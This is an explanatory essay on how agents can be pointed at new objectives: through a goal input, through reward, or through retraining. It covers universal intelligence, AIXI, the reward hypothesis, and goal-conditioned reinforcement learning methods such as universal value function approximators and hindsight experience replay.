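# Giving an agent its goal as an input or through reward: what each costs, and what universal intelligence scores show

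## What it means to point an agent at a new objective

Retargeting an agent means changing which objective it pursues without taking away its ability to pursue objectives. An agent is any system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a chess program, a warehouse robot or, under a broad definition, a thermostat. An operator can retarget some agents by giving them a description of the new goal. With others, the operator has to change the reward, a number the agent receives after each action, and the agent must work out which actions now bring high reward. Universal intelligence, a measure of machine intelligence by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, represents goals only through reward. This raises the question of whether two agents can get the same score and still differ greatly in how easily they take on a new objective.

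Two agents can be equally skilled and still differ in how easily they can be pointed at a new objective. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah (2018) imagined two tic-tac-toe players. One runs minimax using the board and the rules. It traces every continuation to the end of the game, marks each final position as a win, draw or loss, and works backwards, assuming that both sides choose their best move. The other uses a lookup table that lists a move for every board. Both play perfectly and make the same moves.

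Now suppose the operator reverses the game, making a line of three a loss instead of a win. The minimax player plays optimally as soon as it receives the new rule. The table player keeps making the moves that were right under the old rule and, as Shah puts it, "will lose against any opponent with half a brain". Watching the two play any number of games under the old rules would not have revealed this difference.

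The table is small, since nine squares with three possible contents give at most 3⁹ = 19,683 boards, and most of those never arise in play. Even so, making the table player win the reversed game requires reworking much of the table, whereas the minimax player only needs "win" and "loss" swapped in the rules. One commenter objected that a goal must have gone into making the table. Shah agreed, and added that the finished system need not contain that goal. The table player can therefore be retargeted by rerunning whatever process wrote the table under the new rule.

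The minimax player adapts only because somebody tells it the rule. If the operator quietly changed who gets the prize at the end of each game and left the written rules alone, it would play the old game as stubbornly as the table does. A learning player would not. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, describe one that keeps a number V for every position, its current estimate of the chance of winning from there. It usually picks the move that leads to the highest number, sometimes tries another at random, and after each of its usual moves nudges the estimate for the earlier position S_t towards the estimate for the later one:

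V(S_t) ← V(S_t) + α[V(S_{t+1}) − V(S_t)]

Here α is a small positive step size. If α never shrinks to zero, the player keeps adjusting to an opponent whose style slowly changes. If the player also receives each game's result as a number, instead of getting it from rules fixed in advance, it should learn the reversed game too, after many losses and without anyone explaining the change.

### The vocabulary, in a corridor of five cells

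The terms used here come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies agents of this kind. Murphy (2024), in a survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a small example with five cells stacked vertically. From each of the three middle cells the agent can move up or down, and the run, or episode, ends when it enters the top or bottom cell. The agent earns a reward of 1 for entering the bottom cell and 0 for any other move.

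The agent chooses the moves, and the environment is everything else, including the rule that determines the reward. The state is the cell the agent occupies, and the actions are up and down. An observation is the information the agent receives. Here that is the state, but in a dark corridor with identical cells the agent would receive less information and would have to remember its moves to work out where it was. The reward is the 1 or the 0. A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of taking action a in state s, and the best policy here is "always down".

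The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from there onwards, with each step of delay shrinking a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

V_π(s) = E_π[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s]

With γ = 0.9 and the always-down policy, the three middle cells, counting from the bottom, have values 1, 0.9 and 0.81. Because of the discount, the agent gets a higher return by taking fewer steps. With γ = 1, an agent in the middle cell could step up and come back down without reducing its return.

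A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that affects what comes next.

Moving the prize to the top cell changes only the reward function, not the cells, the actions or their effects. The always-down policy, which was perfect before the move, now earns no reward from any starting cell.

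In this vocabulary a policy is only a mapping from states to actions, and Sutton and Barto allow either a lookup table or a long search to do the mapping. Shah's two players therefore have the same policy in ordinary tic-tac-toe, and the same value, since value depends only on the policy and the environment. To express the difference between them, we have to let the goal vary and make it an argument of the policy, π(a | s, g), where g is the goal. Researchers call this a goal-conditioned policy. The minimax player has one, with the rules as g, but the table player's moves don't depend on g.

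Whether the goal belongs to the agent or the environment is partly a matter of convention. Sutton and Barto put the reward in the environment even when a robot computes it inside its own body, on the grounds that the reward "defines the task facing the agent" and so must be beyond the agent's power to change at will. Murphy's survey uses both conventions. In its opening diagram, the agent computes its own reward by comparing its internal state with an internal goal, but in the definition of an MDP a few pages later, the environment sends the reward. The choice hardly matters for a single fixed task, but it matters a lot to anyone who wants to change the task, because it determines whether they have to modify the agent or the environment.

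### Small changes that move the target

The word "retargetability" comes from Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020), which starts from physics rather than reward. The essay defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from a much wider set of starting points, and keeps doing so despite disturbances along the way. Such a system is retargetable if a microscopic change can make it optimize for a different target.

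A robot that moves a vase to a chosen spot can be given a new objective by changing a few memory registers, and it will then take the vase somewhere else just as reliably. Flint also counts a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley as an optimizing system, but no microscopic change will make it roll to another place; one would have to reshape the valley. A tree is in between. It grows towards its full size and recovers from lost branches, and its target is specified in its DNA. But every cell contains that specification, so to get leaves of a different shape one would have to edit all the cells at once.

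The definition requires that the system still optimize after the change, which excludes changes that only break it. Many tiny changes to a robot would break it, and one flipped bit in critical code may be enough. But if a robot's job is to get a ball to the bottom of the valley, flipping the sign in the right computation will make it work to put the ball at the highest point instead, and it will get past obstacles as capably as before. This is the same edit as swapping "win" and "loss" for the minimax player.

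According to *Defining optimization*, an undated page of research notes, the field has no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system, so Flint's is one proposal among others. Krakovna and Kumar (2021), in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, tried to define his idea of retargetability precisely in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. In their version, a pattern p is retargetable for a set of goals if there is a set of contexts C such that, for every goal in the set, a small change to p yields a pattern that reaches that goal in every context in C. A system is more retargetable if it covers more goals (or more interesting ones), needs smaller changes, and works in a wider range of contexts.

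They leave open how to measure a "small" change, but suggest counting the altered cells, measuring the area they cover, or taking the Kolmogorov complexity of the change, which is the length of the shortest program that produces it. One of their examples, a pattern that works as a computer and calculates some function f, can be given a new target with a change that is small by all three measures. Writing a new input x on its tape makes its target the state in which its output reads f(x).

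By that standard, a pocket calculator is highly retargetable for goals such as displaying the product of 7 and 8, so "retargetable" means little unless we specify the set of goals. Krakovna and Kumar also suspect that retargetability is in tension with robustness. If changing the input is enough to change the goal, then anything in the environment that disturbs the input can change the goal too, even if the operator didn't intend it.

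### Search that accepts any goal

John Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, describes what an agent would have to contain for small changes to redirect it across a wide range of goals. A general-purpose search is a process that takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad class and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. Passing in a different goal retargets it. It doesn't have to solve every problem, which would be computationally hopeless. Wentworth's example is a colleague whose jobs over two years included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, moderating online debates and shipping books abroad in time for Christmas.

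The technical example is A*, a standard route-finding algorithm. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, it finds routes to places in between, such as Sacramento or Portland, and builds on those instead of listing whole routes and comparing them. Each of these smaller problems is also a route-finding problem, with a different end point, so a search that can take any end point can call itself to solve them. Wentworth expects training to favour retargetable search partly because the ability to accept a new goal is useful inside a single task, even if no operator ever changes the task.

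Search also needs heuristics, rules of thumb about where to look first, and how well it handles a new goal depends on them. One general way to find heuristics is to drop some of the problem's constraints and solve what remains. If we ignore the walls of a maze, the shortest path to the exit is a straight line, so straight-line distance can guide search in the real maze. This heuristic depends on the maze being a space one moves through, and hardly at all on which exit one wants. Wentworth thinks heuristics in general depend mostly on the environment and only slightly on the objective, so they remain useful when the goal changes.

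Others doubted this in the discussion under a companion post, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), in which Wentworth proposed finding the search process inside a trained AI system and aiming it at a better target. Shah thought trained systems probably wouldn't contain such a process, arguing that a model limited to 10¹⁵ operations can't evaluate 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It may evaluate ten, or a million, but then most of the skill lies in whatever proposed those plans, and applying a new goal at the final choice doesn't change how plans are proposed. Shah later granted that training could plausibly produce a search that calls itself on subproblems, but still expected systems to stay heavily tuned to the tasks they trained on.

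Another commenter gave the example of the chess program Stockfish. Its search could easily use a new objective, such as having as many pawns as possible at some point in the game. But its heuristics for identifying promising moves favor moves that help win, and its tables of solved endgames would be useless for keeping pawns.

The route-finder and chess examples are more consistent with each other than the argument suggests. A route-finder given a new destination can still use distance as its guide, but a chess program told to hoard pawns instead of win has to judge the same positions differently. How much skill an agent loses when its goal changes seems to depend on how much of that skill was specific to the old goal. Shah's minimax player loses none, but only because tic-tac-toe is small enough to search to the end without heuristics.

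### Three routes to a new objective

Operators have three main ways to do the pointing.

- With a goal input, the operator changes a description that reaches the agent through a channel of its own, and the agent sees that description alongside its ordinary observations.
- With reward observed while the agent runs, the operator changes what the environment pays for, and the agent sees only the payments.
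- With retraining, the operator changes the agent's parameters by running a learning algorithm on a new reward, and the finished agent need not see either the goal or the reward.

In the corridor example, the agent is in the middle cell and the prize has just moved to the top. An agent with a goal input receives the word "top" and walks up. The goal description could also be a sentence. Murphy, for example, discusses agents in the video game Minecraft that receive goals such as shearing a sheep for its wool.

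An agent that has to rely on reward may know that one end gives a reward without knowing which. The reward's location is then a hidden context, a fact that determines the task but isn't shown to the agent. The agent starts out considering both ends equally likely. When it walks down and gets nothing, it learns that the reward is at the upper end, and it walks up in later episodes for as long as the reward stays there. In Murphy's general form of this, the agent keeps a probability distribution over whatever it doesn't know and updates it by Bayes' rule after each observation, action and reward. The agent adapts entirely through its memory, without changing its parameters.

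To retrain the agent, the operator runs a learning algorithm on the new reward until the policy's action in all three middle cells is "up". The agent will then climb every time, even if it never receives another reward.

Learning from reward while running can be hard to distinguish from retraining. In Murphy's general model, the agent's internal state changes at every step, while a learning algorithm updates the parameters more slowly. Sutton and Barto's tic-tac-toe player updates its table of values as it plays. Whether it learned the reversed game from reward while running or was retrained depends on whether the agent includes the updating rule or only the table. A practical test is whether the system still needs to receive reward after the operator deploys it.

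## How universal intelligence makes the goal part of the environment

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply to people, dogs, flies and chess programs. They collected definitions from psychologists, looked for what these had in common, and concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To express this mathematically, they needed an agent, environments and goals. Agents and environments are easy to connect, since each can send signals to the other. Goals are harder, because the agent somehow has to know what its goal is. Legg and Hutter couldn't leave goals out, because an agent without one might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but nobody could observe its intelligence.

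### Built in, explained or rewarded

Legg and Hutter first consider having the designer build the goal into the agent. This limits each agent to one goal, and they wanted to allow for more flexible agents. They next consider explaining the goal in language, as we do with people. But we can't assume that machines in general understand language, and explanation has limited use even with a dog or a cat.

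Their solution is an extra channel that carries a single number, the reward, indicating how good the agent's current situation is. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. They call this a blend of the other two options. As with a built-in goal, the agent's goal never changes. As with an explanation, someone outside the agent can direct it toward almost anything, because there is no restriction on what causes the reward. Animal training works the same way. A dog's goal is fixed in the narrow sense that it wants treats, but in a broader sense its goal is whatever the trainer currently gives treats for.

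Making the goal part of the environment loses one advantage of explaining it. A dog trained with treats gets the treat only after the attempt and has to work out what earned it. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that in intelligence tests for animals, solving the task and learning what the task is "become confounded". A rat that does badly in a maze may be bad at mazes, or it may not have discovered the food at the end. They accept this problem for the sake of generality.

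### The Two Coins Game

In the main example, someone tosses two 50-cent coins each round, and the player guesses the number of heads before the coins settle. The player wins both coins if the guess is correct and nothing otherwise. The player is the agent, and its guesses are the actions. The observation is how the coins land, and the reward is $1 or $0. The environment is whatever produces the coins, tosses them and pays out.

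With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, while no heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time, so the best strategy is always to guess 1. With biased coins, another guess may be better. For instance, if each coin lands heads more than two thirds of the time, two heads is the most likely result. An intelligent player would notice this after some rounds and change its guess.

Only the payout rule sets the goal of guessing correctly, since nobody tells the player to do so. Suppose the operator keeps the same fair coins but starts paying for wrong guesses. Guessing either 0 or 2 now wins three quarters of the time, while guessing 1 wins only half the time. In Legg and Hutter's framework, changing the payout rule this way creates a different environment.

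### The score

Formally, an agent π is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action, given the complete history of observations, rewards and actions so far. An environment μ gives the probability of each possible observation and reward that could come next, given the same kind of history. When the two interact they produce a stream of rewards, and the agent's value in that environment is the total it can expect:

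V(π, μ) = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …] ≤ 1

The universal intelligence score adds up these values over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum includes every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never total more than 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits, measured on a chosen reference machine. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. The weights add up to at most 1, which keeps Υ between 0 and 1. Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K.

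The weights are a version of Occam's razor. When an agent has seen only a little of its environment, many hypotheses usually fit what it has seen, and Legg and Hutter think an intelligent agent should favor the simplest. Because simple environments get more weight, agents that favor simple hypotheses score better on average.

The limit on total reward replaces the discount factor γ, which would set one planning horizon for every task. With γ = 0.95, an agent looks only about 20 steps ahead, and any fixed horizon is too short for some tasks. Without γ, each environment sets its own time scale, and an urgent task is one that gives most of its reward early. The environment therefore specifies both what the operator wants and how soon.

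The Two Coins Game as described breaks this limit because a player could keep winning dollars forever. We can fix this by making the prize 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, and so on. With fair coins, a player who always guesses 1 has a value of 1/2 in both the ordinary game and a reversed game that rewards wrong guesses. A player who always guesses 2 has a value of 1/4 in the ordinary game and 3/4 in the reversed one. For any player who ignores the prizes, the two values add up to 1, because each guess wins in exactly one of the games.

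A player who knows from the start which game it is in can get 1/2 + 3/4 = 1¼. A player who has to discover the game, and so its goal, from the first payout can get 1⅛, which is ⅛ less, because it has to guess blindly in the first round, when half of all the prize money is at stake.

Legg and Hutter's ranking of example agents shows how much their score favors agents that respond to reward. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, gets a very low score because chess is only one fairly complex environment among many. They rank it below a crude agent that keeps statistics on the reward that follows each action after each observation, takes the action that looks best 90% of the time, and acts at random otherwise. That agent would be terrible at chess, but it can learn simple patterns in whatever an environment rewards. They also note that Kasparov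 would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. They seem to regard being easy to retarget, at least through reward, as part of intelligence.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

The agent with the highest possible Υ is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined before he and Legg proposed the score. This is no coincidence, since they derived Υ from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had designed around AIXI's equations. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives a simple version of its rule for choosing action a_k in cycle k of a life that lasts m cycles:

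a_k := arg max_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_k + … + r_m] Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…a_m) = o₁r₁…o_m r_m} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The equation is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program that could be the environment, taking the agent's actions as input and outputting observations and rewards when run on a universal computer U. AIXI gives every program consistent with what it has seen so far a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. The square brackets contain the reward still to come. The alternating maximums and sums represent planning to the end of the agent's life, with AIXI taking the best action at each of its turns and averaging over the environment's possible responses. This resembles minimax, with an average in place of the opponent's best move. AIXI takes the first action of the best plan, sees what happens, discards the programs that predicted something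 else, and repeats the calculation.

Since every q outputs rewards as well as observations, each hypothesis about the world is also a hypothesis about the goal. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg and Hutter co-authored, makes this explicit. AIXI starts out uncertain about how the world works and what it will be rewarded for, and it learns about both from experience. It doesn't get the most reward in every environment, but no agent has a higher weighted average reward across environments. AIXI is impossible to compute, so real systems can only approximate it.

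### One world, many environments

Genewein and colleagues define an environment as dynamics (how the world changes and what the agent sees of it) plus a reward function. The same world with two different goals therefore counts as two environments. For example, the five-cell corridor with a prize at the bottom and the same corridor with the prize at the top are separate terms in the sum for Υ.

In this framework, retargeting an agent means replacing μ with a different environment μ′ and leaving π unchanged. Rewards can depend on the whole history, so a corridor where the prize moves partway through a run, after 100 episodes, is a third environment, with a slightly longer program that includes the number 100.

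The score has no separate weight for goals. If we write w for the world and g for the goal, the weight of the pair depends on their joint complexity, which is roughly

K(w, g) ≈ K(w) + K(g | w)

K(g | w) is the length of the shortest program that produces the goal when it already has a description of the world. The approximation is a standard result about Kolmogorov complexity, and the error grows only logarithmically. The weight then splits into two factors:

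2^(−K(w, g)) ≈ 2^(−K(w)) × 2^(−K(g | w))

Goals count more in a simple world, and within a world the goals that are easiest to specify count most. It takes about one bit to say whether the prize is at the top or the bottom of the corridor, so the two versions count about equally. Defining checkmate from scratch takes a fairly long description, but a program for ordinary chess already contains that definition, so a version where the player wins by getting checkmated needs only a few more bits and counts for nearly as much. A goal that takes 20 more bits to specify than another goal in the same world counts about a millionth as much. An agent could therefore do very badly at arbitrary, complicated goals and lose very little of its score.

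An environment's weight doesn't measure its difficulty, though. Legg and Hutter describe an intricate environment that gives maximum reward whatever the agent does. It would be hard to predict, but an agent needs no skill to succeed in it, so it adds the same amount to every agent's score.

*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) allows rewards between −1 and 1, so that environments can also punish. Every environment then has a "dual" with the same dynamics but the opposite goal, because the sign of every reward is flipped. The paper also constructs reference machines on which every program starts with a keyword, POS or NEG, that sets the sign of the rewards. On such a machine, an environment and its dual have the same complexity and therefore the same weight. An agent that ignores rewards behaves the same way in both, so whatever it gains in one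 it loses in the other, and its score is 0.

On these machines, an agent that pursues a built-in goal and ignores reward scores no better than one that acts at random, however good it is at achieving that goal. Shah's minimax player also scores no better than random if it follows the written rules and ignores the prizes. Agents with quite different abilities can therefore all score zero, though a score of exactly zero depends on the machine's symmetry.

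The choice of machine also affects which goals count as simple. Switching machines changes complexities by at most a fixed number of bits, but the weights are exponential, so even a 20-bit difference can change a goal's weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter play this down because the difference should be small for reasonable machines. Alexander and Hutter point out that a machine on which chess environments have the shortest programs would give a measure of chess intelligence.

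### Why fold the goal in?

Legg and Hutter knew that this was a simplification. In an earlier version of their work, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), they wrote that "the most accurate framework" would have an agent, an environment and a separate goal system that rewards the agent based on the state of the environment. The universe itself doesn't define a reward for any particular agent. When someone touches a hot stove, the pain arises inside the person. But Legg and Hutter kept reward out of the agent for much the same reason as Sutton and Barto. An agent in control of its own reward could give itself the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs. They decided that making the goal system part of the environment was good enough for their purposes, though other measures keep the two separate.

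Legg and Hutter had good reasons to give agents their goals through reward. The strongest is that reward assumes no language. A test with written goals would have to use a particular language, and a capable agent that couldn't read it would fail at goals it could otherwise have achieved. With reward, all agents get the same kinds of signals, however they work inside. Legg and Hutter even allow the agent to be a person pressing keys or an impossibly large lookup table.

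It also means that specifying the environment is enough to specify the test. There are no separate instructions for the agent to misunderstand. A computer can run the whole test, which removes the bias a human examiner can introduce when giving feedback as the subject learns.

The design isn't completely neutral, since it favors agents that try to maximize reward. An agent built to follow written instructions may do badly because of the test's format, just as an agent that can't read would fail a written test. Still, responding to a single number is about the least a test could require, while a language for describing goals can be arbitrarily hard to learn. The general approach has also been influential. *On the universal definition of intelligence*, a 2026 paper, places definitions based on adapting to different environments among those closest to a consensus.

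### Is reward enough?

The design works only for goals that can be expressed as reward. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be expressed as maximizing the expected total of a single number. According to *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), that is true only of goals that meet certain conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes two kinds of goals that fail these conditions, and Υ leaves out both. Some involve incomparable outcomes, where neither is better but they aren't equally good. Others involve incommensurable outcomes, where no amount of one thing makes up for losing any of another. For example, a robot might have to avoid even the slightest extra danger, however much speed it would gain.

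Several reward numbers together can express goals that a single number can't. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) cites a proof of this by Miura for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current situation and not on how the agent got there. The paper also acknowledges that having several drives, such as hunger and thirst, isn't a problem in itself, because a fixed formula can combine them into one number. Legg and Hutter's environments can base reward on the whole history, which should recover some of what Markov rewards miss, but this doesn't help with the robot's goal.

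In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) argue that pursuing a single reward in a sufficiently rich world could produce most or all of the abilities we associate with intelligence. For example, an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects might, to do really well, have to learn about tides, persuade people to help, quarry stone and eventually run a pebble-collecting corporation. They contrast this with definitions of general intelligence based on an agent's performance across many environments and goals. In their view, one complex environment and one reward could be enough, and the choice of reward might not matter much. They don't guarantee that agents would learn quickly.

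If they are right, designers don't need a goal input to get a capable agent. But the pebble collector could be capable and still be hard to retarget. One of their examples, the program AlphaZero, learned Go by maximizing wins. The same learning method also produced an excellent chess player, but only by training again on chess.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) make the main objection to *Reward is enough* in *Scalar reward is not enough*. They argue that an agent that has observed only its current reward "has no basis for adapting its behaviour" if that reward changes significantly. They would give the agent several rewards at once. A kitchen robot could get separate rewards for cleanliness, speed and energy use, and learn how to do well on each, even those that don't currently matter. It could then adapt almost immediately when its priorities changed. They also point out that adding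 the rewards together with fixed weights can rule out good compromises, because some of the best trade-offs don't score highest under any choice of weights.

The objection about adapting is strongest against an agent that has learned only which actions lead to its current reward. An agent that has also learned how its world works can reuse that knowledge once it sees what the new reward is for. Silver and colleagues note that agents can learn from observations as well as reward. But if the single reward is the agent's only source of information about its goal, it can't respond to a change in the goal until the rewards reveal it.

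The operator can still state the goal in words, and the reward function turns it into a number. In an example from Silver and Sutton, quoted in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a user asks for help learning Spanish and the system uses the user's exam results as the reward.

The alternative from Vamplew and colleagues also needs more than reward. Their kitchen robot can switch immediately from prioritizing cleanliness to prioritizing speed only if it receives a signal that speed now matters more. A list of new weights would be enough, and such a list is a simple goal input.

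## Agents that take the goal as an input

A list of weights can retarget the kitchen robot only if its policy takes the list as an input. An ordinary policy π(a | s) takes only the state s, so the robot needs a goal-conditioned policy π(a | s, g), which also takes a goal g. The value function can take the goal too, in which case V(s, g) is the highest discounted reward the agent can expect from state s when each reward is computed for goal g.

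In the five-cell corridor with γ = 0.9, the goal is either "bottom" or "top", and all the values fit in a small table.

| State | Goal "bottom" | Goal "top" |
|---|---|---|
| Upper middle cell | 0.81 | 1 |
| Central cell | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Lower middle cell | 1 | 0.81 |

An agent in the central cell with the goal "top" compares the 1 above it with the 0.81 below it and goes up. If the operator changes the goal to "bottom", the agent uses the other column and goes down.

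### Learning about many goals at once

Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, introduced a learning method for agents whose goal keeps changing, such as a delivery robot. The standard method at the time, Q-learning, estimates a number Q(s, a) for each action in each state, the total reward to expect after taking that action, and it does this for one fixed reward function. Kaelbling's method, DG-learning, estimates distances instead. DG(s, a, g) is the expected number of steps to reach g if the agent takes action a in state s and then moves as efficiently as it can. After a step from s to s′, the agent updates its estimate:

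DG(s, a, g) ← (1 − α)DG(s, a, g) + α[1 + min_{a′} DG(s′, a′, g)]

The method has no reward function, although counting 1 for every step amounts to a reward of −1 until the agent arrives.

The update doesn't depend on which goal the agent was pursuing when it took the step. A robot that walks from the kitchen to the hall on its way to the office also learns something about the route from the kitchen to the library. Kaelbling therefore had the agent update its distances to every goal after every step. She reported in *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains* that this version learned to reach changing goals with about a tenth of the data that Q-learning needed. The drawback was the size of the table, which needs an entry for every combination of state, action and goal. A world with 1,000 states and four actions needs four million entries if every state can be a goal.

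In *Horde*, Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011) applied the idea to goals other than places. Their system has many small learners, called demons, that all learn from the same stream of a robot's experience. Each demon has its own reward function and its own rule for when an attempt ends. One might predict how long the robot has before it hits a wall, while another might learn how to drive towards a light.

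In one experiment, a wheeled robot turned left, turned right or stopped, mostly at random, while eight demons each learned how to maximize a different sensor reading. After 100,000 steps, or a little under three hours, all eight had close to optimal policies. A single demon that controlled the robot while it learned needed about 25,000 steps, so training all eight one at a time would have taken about twice as long as training them together. The demons could share the data because they learned off-policy, meaning that each improved its own policy using actions that a different policy had chosen.

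The experimenters changed the robot's goal by handing control to another demon. The choice of demon is a goal input, but it allows only one goal per demon. A new goal needs a new demon, which has to learn its policy from scratch even if an existing demon has nearly the same goal.

### One function for every goal

In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) replaced the many demons with one learned function, V(s, g; θ), where s is the state, g is the goal and θ is the parameters of a neural network. If nearby goals have similar values, a network that has learned about some goals should estimate values for others. The simplest way to train it is to feed in the state and goal together and adjust θ until the output matches known values. They found another method that learned about ten times faster than this one.

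They first arrange the known values in a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal, leaving gaps where they have no value. Next they factor the table, which means finding a short list of numbers for each state, φ(s), and another for each goal, ψ(g), whose dot product (multiply matching entries and add) comes close to the value in the table:

V(s, g) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(g)

The corridor's table can be factored exactly with two numbers per list. The lists for the goals are ψ("bottom") = (1, 1) and ψ("top") = (1, −1). The lists for the three cells, from lowest to highest, are (0.905, 0.095), (0.9, 0) and (0.905, −0.095). For the lowest cell and the goal "top", the dot product is 0.905 − 0.095 = 0.81, which matches the table. The second number shows which end is closer in a cell's list, and which end the agent wants in a goal's list.

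Factoring saves no space in a table this small. But a table with 1,000 states and 1,000 goals has a million entries, while storing seven numbers for each state and seven for each goal takes only 14,000.

Factoring can fill gaps in the table, but it can't produce a list for a goal that has no column. So the last step is to train one network to turn a description of a state into φ(s) and another to turn a description of a goal into ψ(g). When the operator supplies a new goal, the second network produces its ψ(g), and the dot product of φ(s) and ψ(g) gives the goal's value from any state s.

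Schaul and colleagues tested this on small grid worlds. In one test, they trained the agent on a random half of the possible goals, and its policy was good enough to be useful on the other half. This was interpolation, since the training goals were scattered all over the room. A harder test used a maze of four rooms, with all the training goals in three of them. For goals in the fourth room, the policy scored 24% (± 8%), where 0% is random behavior and 100% is optimal. That is clearly better than chance but far from competent, even though the test was still fairly easy in two ways. The network had seen the fourth room's cells as states, though never as goals, and the training data in these early tests contained true values, which a real agent would have to learn.

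In a three-room world, a network that had already learned one set of goals performed well on new goals after 1,000 training samples, while a network trained from scratch needed 100,000.

They also tried the video game Ms. Pac-Man, where each goal was to eat a particular pellet. They trained demons for 150 pellets, used 29 of those demons to train the network, and compared the network's predictions with the demons' values for five other pellets. The two were similar, but the paper gives no figures for how well the resulting policies played.

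### Turning failures into successes

All these methods need some experience of success, which is rare when an agent gets reward only for reaching its goal. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a row of bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent gets −1 at every step until the row matches a target pattern. With 40 bits there are about a trillion patterns, so an agent that starts by acting at random will almost never see any reward other than −1.

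Suppose n is 4, the row starts at 0000 and the target is 1111. The agent flips the first bit, the second, the first again and then the third, ending at 0110. It has missed the target and received −1 for each move, but the same moves would have succeeded if the target had been 0110. Hindsight experience replay stores the episode twice, once with the original goal and once with 0110 as the goal, and recomputes the rewards for the second copy, which gives the agent an example of reaching a goal.

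The relabelling is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not what those actions do. Flipping the third bit has the same result whatever the target is. But the learning algorithm has to work off-policy, since an agent aiming for 0110 would probably have acted differently.

A standard learning algorithm solved the task only up to 13 bits. With relabelling, it solved the task up to 50 bits, where there are about 10¹⁵ possible targets. The agent could have practised only a tiny fraction of those, so it must have learned a general rule, presumably to flip the bits that differ from the target.

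Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck, and pick up and move a box. The goal in each task was the object's target position. The arm learned all three tasks almost perfectly with relabelling and none without it. Training on many goals helped even when the experimenters cared about only one.

Training still requires reward. Relabelling an episode requires a function r(s, a, g) that computes the reward for any substituted goal. For the robot arm, the function checks whether the object is close enough to the target. The trainer supplies this function, and the learning algorithm calls it for every stored move.

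The trained policy takes only the state and the goal as inputs, so it doesn't need the reward function to run. The policy for picking up a box succeeded in two of five trials on a physical robot arm without further training. After retraining in simulation with noise added to its observations, it succeeded in all five.

Kaelbling proposed updating the values for every goal after every step, but this fell out of favor because the computation grows with the number of goals. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) made it practical by having a network output the values for all goals together instead of taking one goal as input. With 512 goals, training ran only 34% slower than with one goal at a time. Relabelling every step 512 times ran 264 times slower than the new method.

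The network learned hard goals well but did worse on some easy ones, apparently because it has to divide its capacity among all the goals, no matter which one the operator chooses. Matthews and colleagues got better results by using this network to teach a second one that, unlike the first, takes the goal as input.

### The goal as part of the state

Mathematically, a goal-conditioned problem is an ordinary Markov decision process with a larger state. The new state is the pair (s, g), and the goal stays the same during an episode:

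P((s′, g) | (s, g), a) = P(s′ | s, a)

R((s, g), a) = r(s, a, g)

The corridor's three middle cells and two goals make six such states. Programmers often make the goal literally part of the state. Andrychowicz and colleagues append the goal to each state they store, and *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (2021) describes the goal as part of the state that the policy receives.

This equivalence means that goal-conditioned agents need no new theory of optimal behavior. Any algorithm that works for ordinary decision processes can run on the pairs, and any guarantee that holds for the larger process still applies. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence can also include goal inputs. One of their environments could be a corridor with a prize at one end and a sign that shows which end, "top" or "bottom". The sign is an observation, and an agent that learns from reward can discover that following it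 leads to the prize.

In another environment, of almost the same complexity, the sign always names the wrong end. A reward-inferring agent treats a goal description as evidence about reward, so it can learn from the rewards it observes to do the opposite of what the sign shows. A finished goal-conditioned agent that takes the sign as its goal doesn't use reward, so it will go to the wrong end every time.

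The equivalence doesn't determine how fast an agent learns. Q-learning can run on state-goal pairs but, as Kaelbling pointed out, it doesn't exploit the problem's structure. It treats "kitchen, heading for the office" and "kitchen, heading for the library" as unrelated states, although the same doors lead out of the kitchen in both cases. All-goals updating and relabelling depend on knowing which part of the state is the goal and that the goal doesn't affect the dynamics.

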